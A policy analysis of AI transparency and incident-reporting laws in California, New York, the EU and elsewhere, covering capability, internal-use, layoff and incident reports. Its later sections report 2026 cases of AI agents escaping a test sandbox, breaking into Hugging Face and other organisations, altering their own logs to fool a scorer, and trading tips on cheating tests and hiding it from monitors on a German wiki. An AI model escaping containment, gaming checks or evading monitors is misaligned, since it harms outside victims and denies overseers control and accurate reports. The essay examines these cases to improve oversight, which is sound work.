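The *specification gap* is the difference between a law's stated goal and the information it requires companies to report. For example, people need some way to query a model's training data to find out whether it includes their personal information, because general descriptions of the data won't show this. No current policy provides one. California's capability rules have a similar gap. The legislature declared that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, but the act requires summaries in whatever form the company chooses. Officials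 could therefore receive fully compliant reports from two developers and still be unable to tell which model is better at hacking.

An *enforcement gap* exists when nobody makes sure that disclosures are accurate. Shen and colleagues cite American nutrition labels, a popular model for AI transparency, as a warning. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two responsible agencies later stopped random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. California's law on training data names no enforcement agency, and penalties would probably be at most $2,500 per violation. SB 53, by contrast, gives the Attorney General the power to sue and sets a far higher maximum penalty.

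Outsiders can also check capability reports more easily than reports about training data. A tester with proper access can repeat a hacking test and see whether the model gets the same score, but nobody can find out by questioning a model whether people consented to the use of their data.

The third failure, the *impact gap*, arises when accurate information changes neither what developers do nor what the public understands. The Code does better here than a pure reporting rule because signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable, and the report must explain that decision. But the company still decides what counts as acceptable, so nobody will act on the report unless the AI Office is willing to challenge poor justifications.

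### Making the figures comparable

Regulators could require every developer to run the same tests with the same tools, number of attempts and computing budget. Officials could then compare models and follow changes over time. But fixed tests soon become too easy, companies can train for them, and a computing budget that suits every developer will fall short of what a determined attacker would use. It is probably best to require two results, one under standard conditions and one from the developer's best effort. In the hacking example, a report giving both 30 and 62 would be much more useful than one giving either figure alone.

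Companies could state the effort behind each score with little extra work, because they already have the information. A short form could record the version tested, the tools and scaffold, the number of attempts, the computing budget, the staff time, and whether the safeguards were on. The Code already requires much of this in the Model Report. New York's DIGIT office might be able to require it by regulation, while California would probably need new legislation. Readers could not tell from the form whether the testers were any good, but they could easily spot a score based on a single attempt.

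Outside testers can judge how well a developer tested its model, as well as how much testing it did. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry's own safety body, distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine how a developer ran its tests and whether its conclusions follow, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods. A confirmatory assessment is likely to be cheaper and would catch errors and exaggerated conclusions, but a robustness assessment has a better chance of revealing that the developer's whole approach to elicitation was too weak.

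The Code requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed, or an early search has found nobody suitable. If the search fails, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. After release, it must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is no riskier than an assessed one. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

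These are much stronger terms than outside testers usually get, but the Code does not define "adequate" access precisely. California and New York require large developers only to describe how far outsiders were involved, so a developer can lawfully choose its own evaluators or use none. Bommasani and colleagues recommended legal safe harbours for outside evaluators, which would protect researchers who test a model without the developer's invitation. Such protection would be especially useful in those two states.

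## Usage reports: inside the company and across the economy

A usage report describes how, where or how much an organisation uses AI. Developers may use their strongest models internally for months before release, so a capability report published at release comes too late to inform anyone during that period. Other employers and government departments also use AI, and officials who want to know how this affects jobs or public decisions have mostly relied on asking these organisations.

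### Internal use in California and New York

AI companies increasingly use their own models to write training code, generate training data and evaluate other models. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that a compromised model, or one pursuing goals its developers did not intend, could manipulate safety research or poison the data used to train its successor. Anthropic has disclosed that its staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of the model's development, and that it made them four times as productive on average.

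Large frontier developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries on internal use of their models, usually every three months, which must cover "any assessment of catastrophic risk". New York's rule, which starts in January 2027, is almost the same. Neither state requires developers to report how many staff use a model, what they use it for or how much compute it consumes, so the summaries are mainly risk reports.

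Because the requirement covers "any" assessment, a company that carried out none during a quarter seems to have nothing to summarise. It can't avoid assessments entirely, because it must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use. But it decides how often and how thoroughly to assess. The acts do not set a minimum length or list of contents for a summary. The state's filing page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal and repeats the statutory wording but provides no template.

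The summaries cover even less because the threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. A model that repeatedly tampered with its developer's tests might not meet that threshold, although an official would probably want to know about the tampering.

In New York, summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, according to guidance described by National Law Review. If a company starts using a new model internally on 2 January, the state may not learn of it until 30 April. By then the company may have released the model or used it to build the next one.

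Both states keep the summaries from the public and limit access to officials who need them or are authorised to see them. New York's office may pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. The equivalent clause in California's act covers incident reports and employee warnings but does not mention the summaries. California's Attorney General, the only official who can sue under the act, may therefore not see them routinely.

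New York's reviewing staff is still small. WRFA, a local radio station, reported in September 2026 that the office had just made its first full-time hire, though other staff in the Department of Financial Services were already working on the law.

### A fuller set of questions

Charnock and colleagues wrote their proposal to fill gaps in the statutes. They count a model as internally deployed if it performs "privileged tasks", which shape the developer's research, development or core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. Earlier researchers had counted only models reserved for the developer. The broader definition seems better for reporting, because releasing a model does not make its access to the company's training systems safer.

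The proposal groups its questions into four categories.

| Category | Examples of what a developer would report | Main drawback for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores; how far internal models exceed public ones; share of internal computing that goes to them | Competitors learn about its strategy |
| Usage | Types of task; how long models work without human direction; share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews | Reveals working methods; may attract criticism |
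| Safety mitigations | Monitoring systems; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Weak procedures damage its reputation |

Charnock and colleagues would publish broad summaries and give sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. If companies cannot answer everything, they suggest starting with four questions:

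- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond
- how far its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models
- which safeguards it has in place
- what share of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how

Only the last of these requires a number, and regulators would need the total as well as the share, because a share alone can mislead. Suppose internal models make 10,000 changes in one quarter and people review 95 per cent of them, which leaves 500 unreviewed. If the models make 40,000 changes in the next quarter, the same percentage leaves 2,000. The priority list also omits the share of computing that goes to internal models, though officials could compare this item with hardware records most easily. The proposal's reason for caution is that a rival who learned of a sudden increase might speed up its own work.

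Reports would be due every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its models changed significantly. The fixed deadline matters because the company would decide what counts as a significant change. The paper cites Delaney and colleagues' suggestion that a report's depth should depend on how much the risk has grown, so that a company with little to add could mostly reaffirm its previous report. This would save work and still give the regulator a dated statement that little had changed.

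### Would developers mislead?

Charnock and colleagues think developers have only "weak incentives to mislead" in these reports. They point out that California already makes companies publish their safety frameworks, which gives regulators a written record to use if a company's claims later prove false.

A written record deters false statements only if someone is likely to check it. Companies can reasonably expect that for plain facts. If a company claims to monitor all its internal coding agents, some employees will probably know whether it does, and California protects employees who report certain dangers or violations. But the public record consists mainly of promises about method, and the quarterly summaries are confidential, so journalists, competitors and most former employees cannot compare them with what they know.

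The paper itself acknowledges that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can examine its models and systems, and that companies may be reluctant to reveal weak safeguards. It also cites the evaluator METR's concern that pressure to publish may discourage companies from looking too closely at their own practices. A company that avoids a difficult test can file an honest report with nothing alarming in it. Companies may well have little incentive to lie outright, but they probably have more incentive to leave questions unexamined, and the phrase "any assessment" does little to counter it.

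Outside access would make the claim easier to accept. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. After Charnock and colleagues submitted their paper, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report. Both arrangements were voluntary, and neither state requires them.

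### Automation on New York's layoff notices

New York has already tried asking ordinary employers about the effects of AI. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) law requires larger employers to notify the state before mass layoffs. In March 2025, on Governor Hochul's instructions, the Department of Labor added a checkbox to the notice form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" had contributed to the layoffs. Employers who tick it must name the technology, according to National Law Review.

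In nearly a year, 162 employers sent New York more than 750 notices affecting almost 28,300 workers, and none gave AI as a reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* The employers included Amazon and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York’s Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026). An agency spokesperson confirmed that no notice had attributed layoffs to automation of any kind.

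Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, gives two possible explanations: AI is not driving layoffs in New York, or employers are not accurately reporting their reasons for layoffs.

The number of employers lets us test the first explanation, if every employer understood the question and answered honestly. Let p be the chance that automation contributed to a given employer's layoffs. If the employers' cases are independent, the chance that all 162 truthfully leave the box blank is (1 − p)^162. This is about 20 per cent if p is 1 per cent, 4 per cent if p is 2 per cent, and only one in 4,000 if p is 5 per cent. Honest reporting is therefore plausible only if automation contributed to layoffs at very few of these employers.

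Public announcements suggest a higher figure. American employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21 per cent of the total, according to Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts. But most of New York's first year fell in 2025, when employers cited AI for only 54,694 cuts in the same months. Companies may also exaggerate AI's role in their announcements, since investors may prefer to hear that a company is automating than that its sales are falling. The gap is consistent with some concealment in New York but does not prove there was any.

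Some layoffs are too small to require a notice. According to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*, New York employers with at least 50 full-time employees must file if they lay off 25 or more who make up at least a third of the staff at one location, or 250 in total. Thubron's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* reports a nurses' union's claim that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx had used software to replace 12 nurses who reviewed patient records. The hospital called the union's claims inaccurate. Layoffs of that size would not by themselves require a notice, and the two sides dispute whether software replaced the nurses, which is what the checkbox is meant to record.

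The form also makes it easiest to leave the box blank. An employer may do so because automation played no part, because nobody considered the question, or because ticking the box would attract attention. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer quoted by Giella, says employers need clear guidance on what counts and whether they must answer. Separate boxes for "yes", "no" and "not assessed" would at least distinguish a denial from a skipped question.

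### New duties to report job losses

California's test is narrower. Governor Newsom signed SB 951 on 30 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures*. The law applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination "in whole or in substantial part". The employer must then state at the top of its notice that it concerns a technology displacement, and list how many jobs are affected, which functions it will automate and what type of technology it will use. The state will publish quarterly totals. National Law Review gives the starting date as 1 January 2027, while Giella gives July 2027.

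The details will be useful if employers supply them, but each employer must first decide that automation was a substantial cause. A company that cuts 40 support staff after installing a chatbot and losing a large customer could defend several answers. Connecticut's law, in force since October, seems more direct. Giella describes it as requiring layoff notices to address whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technological change.

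New York's legislature went further in June 2026 by passing the AI Labor Information Act. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) explains that the act would cover businesses operating in the state with more than 50 employees, and publicly traded ones of any size. Each year they would estimate how many workers they had displaced, hired or given different hours "in whole or in part" because of AI. They would also report positions left unfilled, the tasks AI performs and any human oversight. Failure to report could cost up to $500 a day. The sponsor had proposed taxing companies that replaced workers with AI, but dropped the tax.

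An annual return from every covered employer would be much easier to interpret than a checkbox on a layoff notice. It would include smaller layoffs and jobs that were cut when people left, and an employer that reported no displacement would have to enter a zero. The estimates would still be rough, because employers could interpret "in part" differently. In the example of the 40 support staff, one employer could justify reporting all 40, while another might report only the 15 whose questions the chatbot now answers.

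The first reports would be due on 1 March 2027 and cover 2026, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*. Employers would therefore have to reconstruct data for a year in which many kept no suitable records. The bill was still awaiting the governor's decision in late August, according to New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), and the governor appears to have neither signed nor vetoed it since.

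Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a similar proposal in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, on 5 November 2025, and it was referred to committee (U.S. Senate, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, 2025). Under the bill, the Department of Labor would collect figures on layoffs linked to AI from large companies and from federal agencies, and would publish the results. The reports would be quarterly and would cover hiring as well as job losses (The Washington Times, 2025). GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* lists the bill as one of six on AI's labour-market effects introduced in the year to 15 March 2026. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Neither version has become law, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January.

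### New York City's hiring law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. Employers that use software to score or rank people for hiring or promotion must commission an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Each employer decides whether these duties apply to it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers did not conclude that the rest had broken the law.

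The law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, software does this when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that considers a score alongside several other factors may decide it is exempt, and it does not have to publish that decision. Outsiders cannot see how a hiring manager weighed a score, so they cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

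A simple equation shows how little the count reveals. If only covered employers publish audits, then:

share that publish = share covered × compliance rate

Of the 391 employers, 18 (4.6 per cent) published. The compliance rate would be about 92 per cent if the law covered 5 per cent of the employers, but only about 9 per cent if it covered half. The count fits both cases equally well, and checking more websites would not show which is correct without separate evidence of how many employers the law covers.

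The published audits may also be unrepresentative. They divide each group's selection rate by that of the most often selected group, and nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for fairness in American employment cases. The software may be fair, but an employer with a bad result also has more reason to decide that the law does not apply and publish nothing.

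The New York State Comptroller's audit *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city had done little to resolve this uncertainty. The responsible department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Job applicants rarely know that software has scored them, so the small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers complied.

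### Governments' own use of AI

Public bodies' reports on their use of AI are also incomplete, though these bodies have less commercial reason to hide it. American federal agencies must publish annual inventories of their AI uses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 20 agencies had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses. Fifteen of the 20 inventories had missing or inaccurate data. The combined inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses, but the increase may reflect better reporting as well as wider use. The inventories also omit much of the government's most sensitive AI, because military and intelligence uses are largely exempt.

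Agencies can also overcount their uses of AI, so they need a workable definition of it before they start counting. The same audit office found in 2024 that one of the two AI cybersecurity uses listed in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory was not AI.

Britain made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard mandatory for central government departments in 2024. Departments must publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals directly with the public. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records as of January 2025. In an earlier National Audit Office survey, 37 per cent of the 87 public bodies that responded were using AI. The two figures are not directly comparable, because many internal tools need no record and some surveyed bodies were not required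 to publish records. A department without a record may have no qualifying tool, rely on an exemption or be late in publishing.

### When an empty return cannot be read

These schemes differ in subject and size, but in most of them the filer first makes a judgement that the authority cannot see. If the filer decides "no", the authority receives nothing or a blank box.

| Report | Judgement left to the filer | What an empty return may mean |
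|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summary, California and New York | When and how to assess the risk | No assessment that quarter, a different schedule, or a failure to file |
| Layoff checkbox, New York | Whether automation contributed | No automation, a skipped question, or concealment |
| Bias audit, New York City | Whether software substantially affected the decision | No such software, a claimed exemption, or a violation |
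| Algorithm record, United Kingdom | Whether a tool qualifies | No qualifying tool, an exemption, or a late record |

These blanks would be easier to interpret if everyone in a group that the authority can identify independently, such as every employer above a certain size, had to answer. Those claiming that the duty does not apply would state why and name the person who made the decision. The 2024 federal compute proposal partly did this by requiring companies that had once filed to confirm in later quarters that they had no new activity. Heavier fines would not make the blanks easier to interpret, because officials would still have to find out which filers were covered.

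Factual questions would also leave less room for judgement. An employer may not know whether AI "contributed" to a layoff, but it can say whether it bought software in the past year that performs tasks the laid-off workers used to do. Officials could check the answer against invoices and compare employers that gave different answers, though a yes would not prove that the software caused the layoff.

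Requiring every employer to file a return is a greater burden when there are thousands of them, and most of their answers would be of little interest. The burden is small for frontier developers because there are few of them. New York's registration requirement will give its office a list of the companies that should be sending quarterly summaries, so staff can contact any that do not. California has no equivalent requirement, so its officials must first work out who should have filed.

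## Incident reports: what the events of 2026 showed

An incident report is a notice to an authority, due within a fixed time, that something harmful or dangerous has happened. To file one, a company has to notice the event, work out whether its own model was involved and decide whether the event fits a legal definition. Officials cannot see these judgements. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several cases in which their models had got into other organisations' systems, and these cases give some evidence of how the definitions work in practice.

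### What counts as an incident

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lists four kinds:

1. Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
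4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically, according to the July 2026 legal analysis *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, so they leave out many events that officials would want to know about. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody had yet been harmed, the developer would not have to tell the state. The second kind adds little because the threshold for a catastrophic risk, such as $1 billion in damage, is so high. On a natural reading, a developer would not have to report a model that caused $900 million in damage but injured nobody and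 did not deceive the developer.

The EU's term, "serious incident", covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Property damage doesn't have to reach a $1 billion minimum, but the word "serious" leaves companies considerable discretion over what to report.

### The deadlines

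| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Discovering the incident | 15 days |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it has | 72 hours |
| Both states, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Discovering that risk | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
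| EU AI Act | Not specified | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | 2 days |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | The same | 5 days |
| EU Code: death | The same | 10 days |
| EU Code: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | The same | 15 days |

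Press accounts sometimes give the wrong source for the European reporting deadlines. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, attributes limits of two and 15 days to Article 55 of the AI Act. Article 55, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires reports "without undue delay". The day limits come from a chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). They apply, "save in exceptional circumstances", to OpenAI and Anthropic because both signed the Code, while companies that have not signed have no fixed number of days.

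The Code sets a five-day limit for reporting cyberattacks, which are not on the Act's own list of serious incidents. The more natural reading seems to be that a cyberattack must be reported even if it caused none of the listed harms, such as serious damage to property, since the Code would be unlikely to set a deadline for reports that nobody had to make. But a signatory could argue that only attacks that caused such harm need a report, because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority.

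The start of a reporting period can matter more than its length. California's period starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, but Counsel Stack's copy of the reporting section does not explain whether a company has "discovered" one while its lawyers are still debating how to classify the event. New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* starts the period once the developer knows enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a developer there could not gain time by leaving the question open.

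The reports also differ in content. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Signatories of the Code must also describe the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and their response. They must update the report at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final version analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving it. Arnold and Llerena list questions that a minimal state report could leave unanswered, such as how the company detected the event and whether it had missed earlier warnings.

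### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on two OpenAI models escaped their closed environment during an internal test of hacking skills. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research later found that the agents had also tampered with the logs of their own actions.

The attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were the intruders until 20 July, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

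If the event was reportable, every deadline would probably have been counted from 20 July, making a report due by 23 July under New York's rule, 25 July under the Code and 4 August in California. The European Commission confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified it, according to the Spanish news agency EFE (*Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). Commission officials later said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before making them public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

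OpenAI therefore seems to have told the Commission sooner than even New York's rule would have required. A shorter deadline would have made almost no difference, because most of the delay came before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Its monitoring had failed to alert the staff running the test.

The California agency that receives incident reports said that the breach did not have to be reported. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". No court has ruled on the agency's view. The Attorney General has announced an investigation of the breach.

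Nobody was reported injured, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. Arnold and Llerena divide it into three elements and find some doubt about each:

- **Deception of the developer.** In July they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The findings about altered logs, published on 26 August, make this element easier to satisfy. The agents were mainly trying to fool the test's automated scorer, but the scorer was arguably one of OpenAI's controls.
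- **Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, and had not set out to see whether they would deceive it or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that.
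- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, and so was a long way from a disaster on the statute's scale.

The third element can reasonably be argued the other way. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three types of conduct that the statute says can create a catastrophic risk. The element also requires the event to demonstrate a greater risk, which it can do without the disaster having happened. Snow gave the state's view 16 days before the evidence of tampering came out, so the agency may have had good grounds for it then but weaker ones now.

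Arnold and Llerena object more generally that a developer would have to investigate to settle these points, even though a report is meant to supply the facts that an investigation needs. This legal reading had little practical effect in July because Hugging Face and OpenAI had both published accounts. If the agents had attacked a company that never noticed, the same reading would have left the state with no information about the attack.

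### The German wiki

Between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, as a message board. The researchers who found them counted 14,666 edits in that period. Some posts were tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests and hiding it from human monitors.

OpenAI confirmed the episode in early September, after Reuters reported it. It described the events as "misalignment", meaning that an AI system fails to follow human intentions, and compared them with cases it had already disclosed. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour, and promised to publish its own framework. This defence has some force, because models often misbehave during training in ways that affect nobody outside the company, and announcing every case would make the important ones harder to find.

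The timing is harder to defend. OpenAI has not disclosed when it learned of the agents' activity. Nolan reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not address the allegation about executives. After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked the company whether it knew of any similar cases, and Ryan said it refused to answer. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that existing American transparency laws would not cover such events, and that lawmakers should expand them because "voluntary disclosure has its limits".

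It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki episode to the European Commission. When asked about the wiki on 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when (EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*). Nolan took this to mean a report on the wiki, as did Hennis (2026) in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article on a compliance trainer's site. But Regnier's quoted words do not identify the event, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki. Euractiv's account is later and more specific, so it is probably right, and Regnier may have been referring to the July notification.

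Hennis argues that the wiki episode does not clearly qualify as a serious incident, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and a dormant website full of agents' chatter is far from serious harm to property. If OpenAI reported it, the company went beyond its duty, which Hennis thinks the Code encourages by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". If OpenAI did not report it, the company read the definition of a serious incident narrowly.

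In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. The European Commission told Euractiv that it was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

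The Code gives the Commission another way to learn of lesser events. A serious incident or "near miss" can oblige a signatory to update its Model Report, and the signatory must send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. But the Code's glossary does not appear to settle what counts as a near miss, so this too depends on the company's judgement.

### Events that nobody has noticed

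After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into the systems of outside organisations, according to *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an article on the German technology site Hardwareluxx. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July and later disclosed a fourth incident that the review had missed. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of that summer's incidents, includes all four.

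No deadline could have produced an earlier report of these events, because a company cannot report what it has not detected. Ordinary spot checks can easily miss incidents this rare (four in 140,000 runs, or one in 35,000). If a company examined a random 1 per cent of its runs and recognised every incident it saw, it would have about a 4 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four (1 − 0.99^4). With a 10 per cent sample, the chance would be 34 per cent. Anthropic searched far more thoroughly than that and still missed one, so the true number may be higher than four.

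The missed incident also makes other developers' silence hard to interpret. A company with no incidents to report may have safer models, or it may not have looked for them. KQED made this point in July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures. Meta has since disclosed incidents too. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that their evidence is "selected by disclosure", so it cannot show how often models behave this way.

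The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in sources such as media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell outsiders about any channels for reporting incidents directly. Hennis points out that the Code's suggested methods include monitoring public forums, and the wiki was a public forum. The reporting sections of the California and New York acts contain no such instructions. They let members of the public file reports, so a victim like Hugging Face could alert the state directly, but the agencies have no duty to review those reports.

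### Models that are still in testing

Most of these events happened while companies were training or testing their models, and it is disputed whether the EU's AI Act applies at that stage. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before they reach the market (reproduced by AGORA). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Experts cited by Hardwareluxx therefore think the Act does not cover the Hugging Face breach or Anthropic's incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach.

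One basis for the wider reading is a recital in the Act's preamble, which calls for a report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Including development would mean little if the duty began only at release. The Code also commits its signatories to tracking and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under the Commission's guidelines begins well before release. But a recital cannot override an article, and neither the Code nor the guidelines can extend the Act.

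A Commission official has suggested an intermediate position, that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews. The exemption for testing already does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and an escape arguably turns a closed test into something similar, though unintended. On this view, a developer would not have to report misbehaviour inside the test environment but might have to file a report once the model got out. The wiki episode involved a German site but caused little apparent harm, so it could meet the official's condition without being a serious incident.

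Whether each model had been released may also matter. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face breach to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released by late August, and to an internal research prototype that led the attack. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market in early July, the exemption for work before release would be hard to apply to it. The case for exempting the prototype is much stronger. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

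The Commission is acting as if it has jurisdiction. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Hardwareluxx, it considered their voluntary accounts insufficient and asked for details of their security, external evaluations and monitoring. It has not announced any finding of a breach. If either company challenges a demand in court, the judges may have to decide how far the exemption extends.

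The table separates what is known about the two OpenAI events from opinions about what the law required.

| Event and law | Established | Legal opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, California | A state official said that it "did not meet the threshold"; both companies disclosed it publicly | Arnold and Llerena: arguably not reportable, with doubt about every element |
| Hugging Face, New York | The act was not in force | The definition is the same as California's, so the answer would probably be too |
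| Hugging Face, EU | OpenAI notified the Commission in July | Herbosch: reportable. Experts cited by Hardwareluxx: the Act does not apply |
| German wiki, California | OpenAI confirmed it publicly only after Reuters' report; any filing with the state would be confidential | Mission Local and Johnston: not covered |
| German wiki, New York | The act was not in force | The definition is the same as California's, so the answer would probably be too |
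| German wiki, EU | The Commission knew of it by 7 September; press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported it | Hennis: does not clearly qualify as a serious incident |

### Who decides what to call an event

A company can under-report without hiding anything from its own staff, by classifying a reportable event as something it has no duty to report. If its researchers call the event "misalignment", they may study it and perhaps describe it in a paper months later. If the security team calls it a "security incident", the company will probably contact the victim and perhaps the police. California's 15-day reporting deadline matters only if someone decides that the event is "critical".

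Companies that classify an event as misalignment are not always being dishonest. OpenAI's description of the wiki episode as misalignment is accurate as far as it goes, but the same event can also be a legal incident. A company under-reports when an event meets the legal definition and it still classifies the event only as misalignment. Lemieux and Abouzeid object to the term "misalignment" for a different reason. They call it "the developer's word" and argue that it keeps attention on the developer's own systems and leaves out the platforms and victims affected.

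Officials can rarely correct a wrong classification, because they receive reports only of events that the company considered reportable. California could give an opinion on the Hugging Face breach because the breach was already in the news. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that companies currently decide how, when and what to report. The framework OpenAI announced in September may speed up its disclosures, but OpenAI will still apply its own categories.

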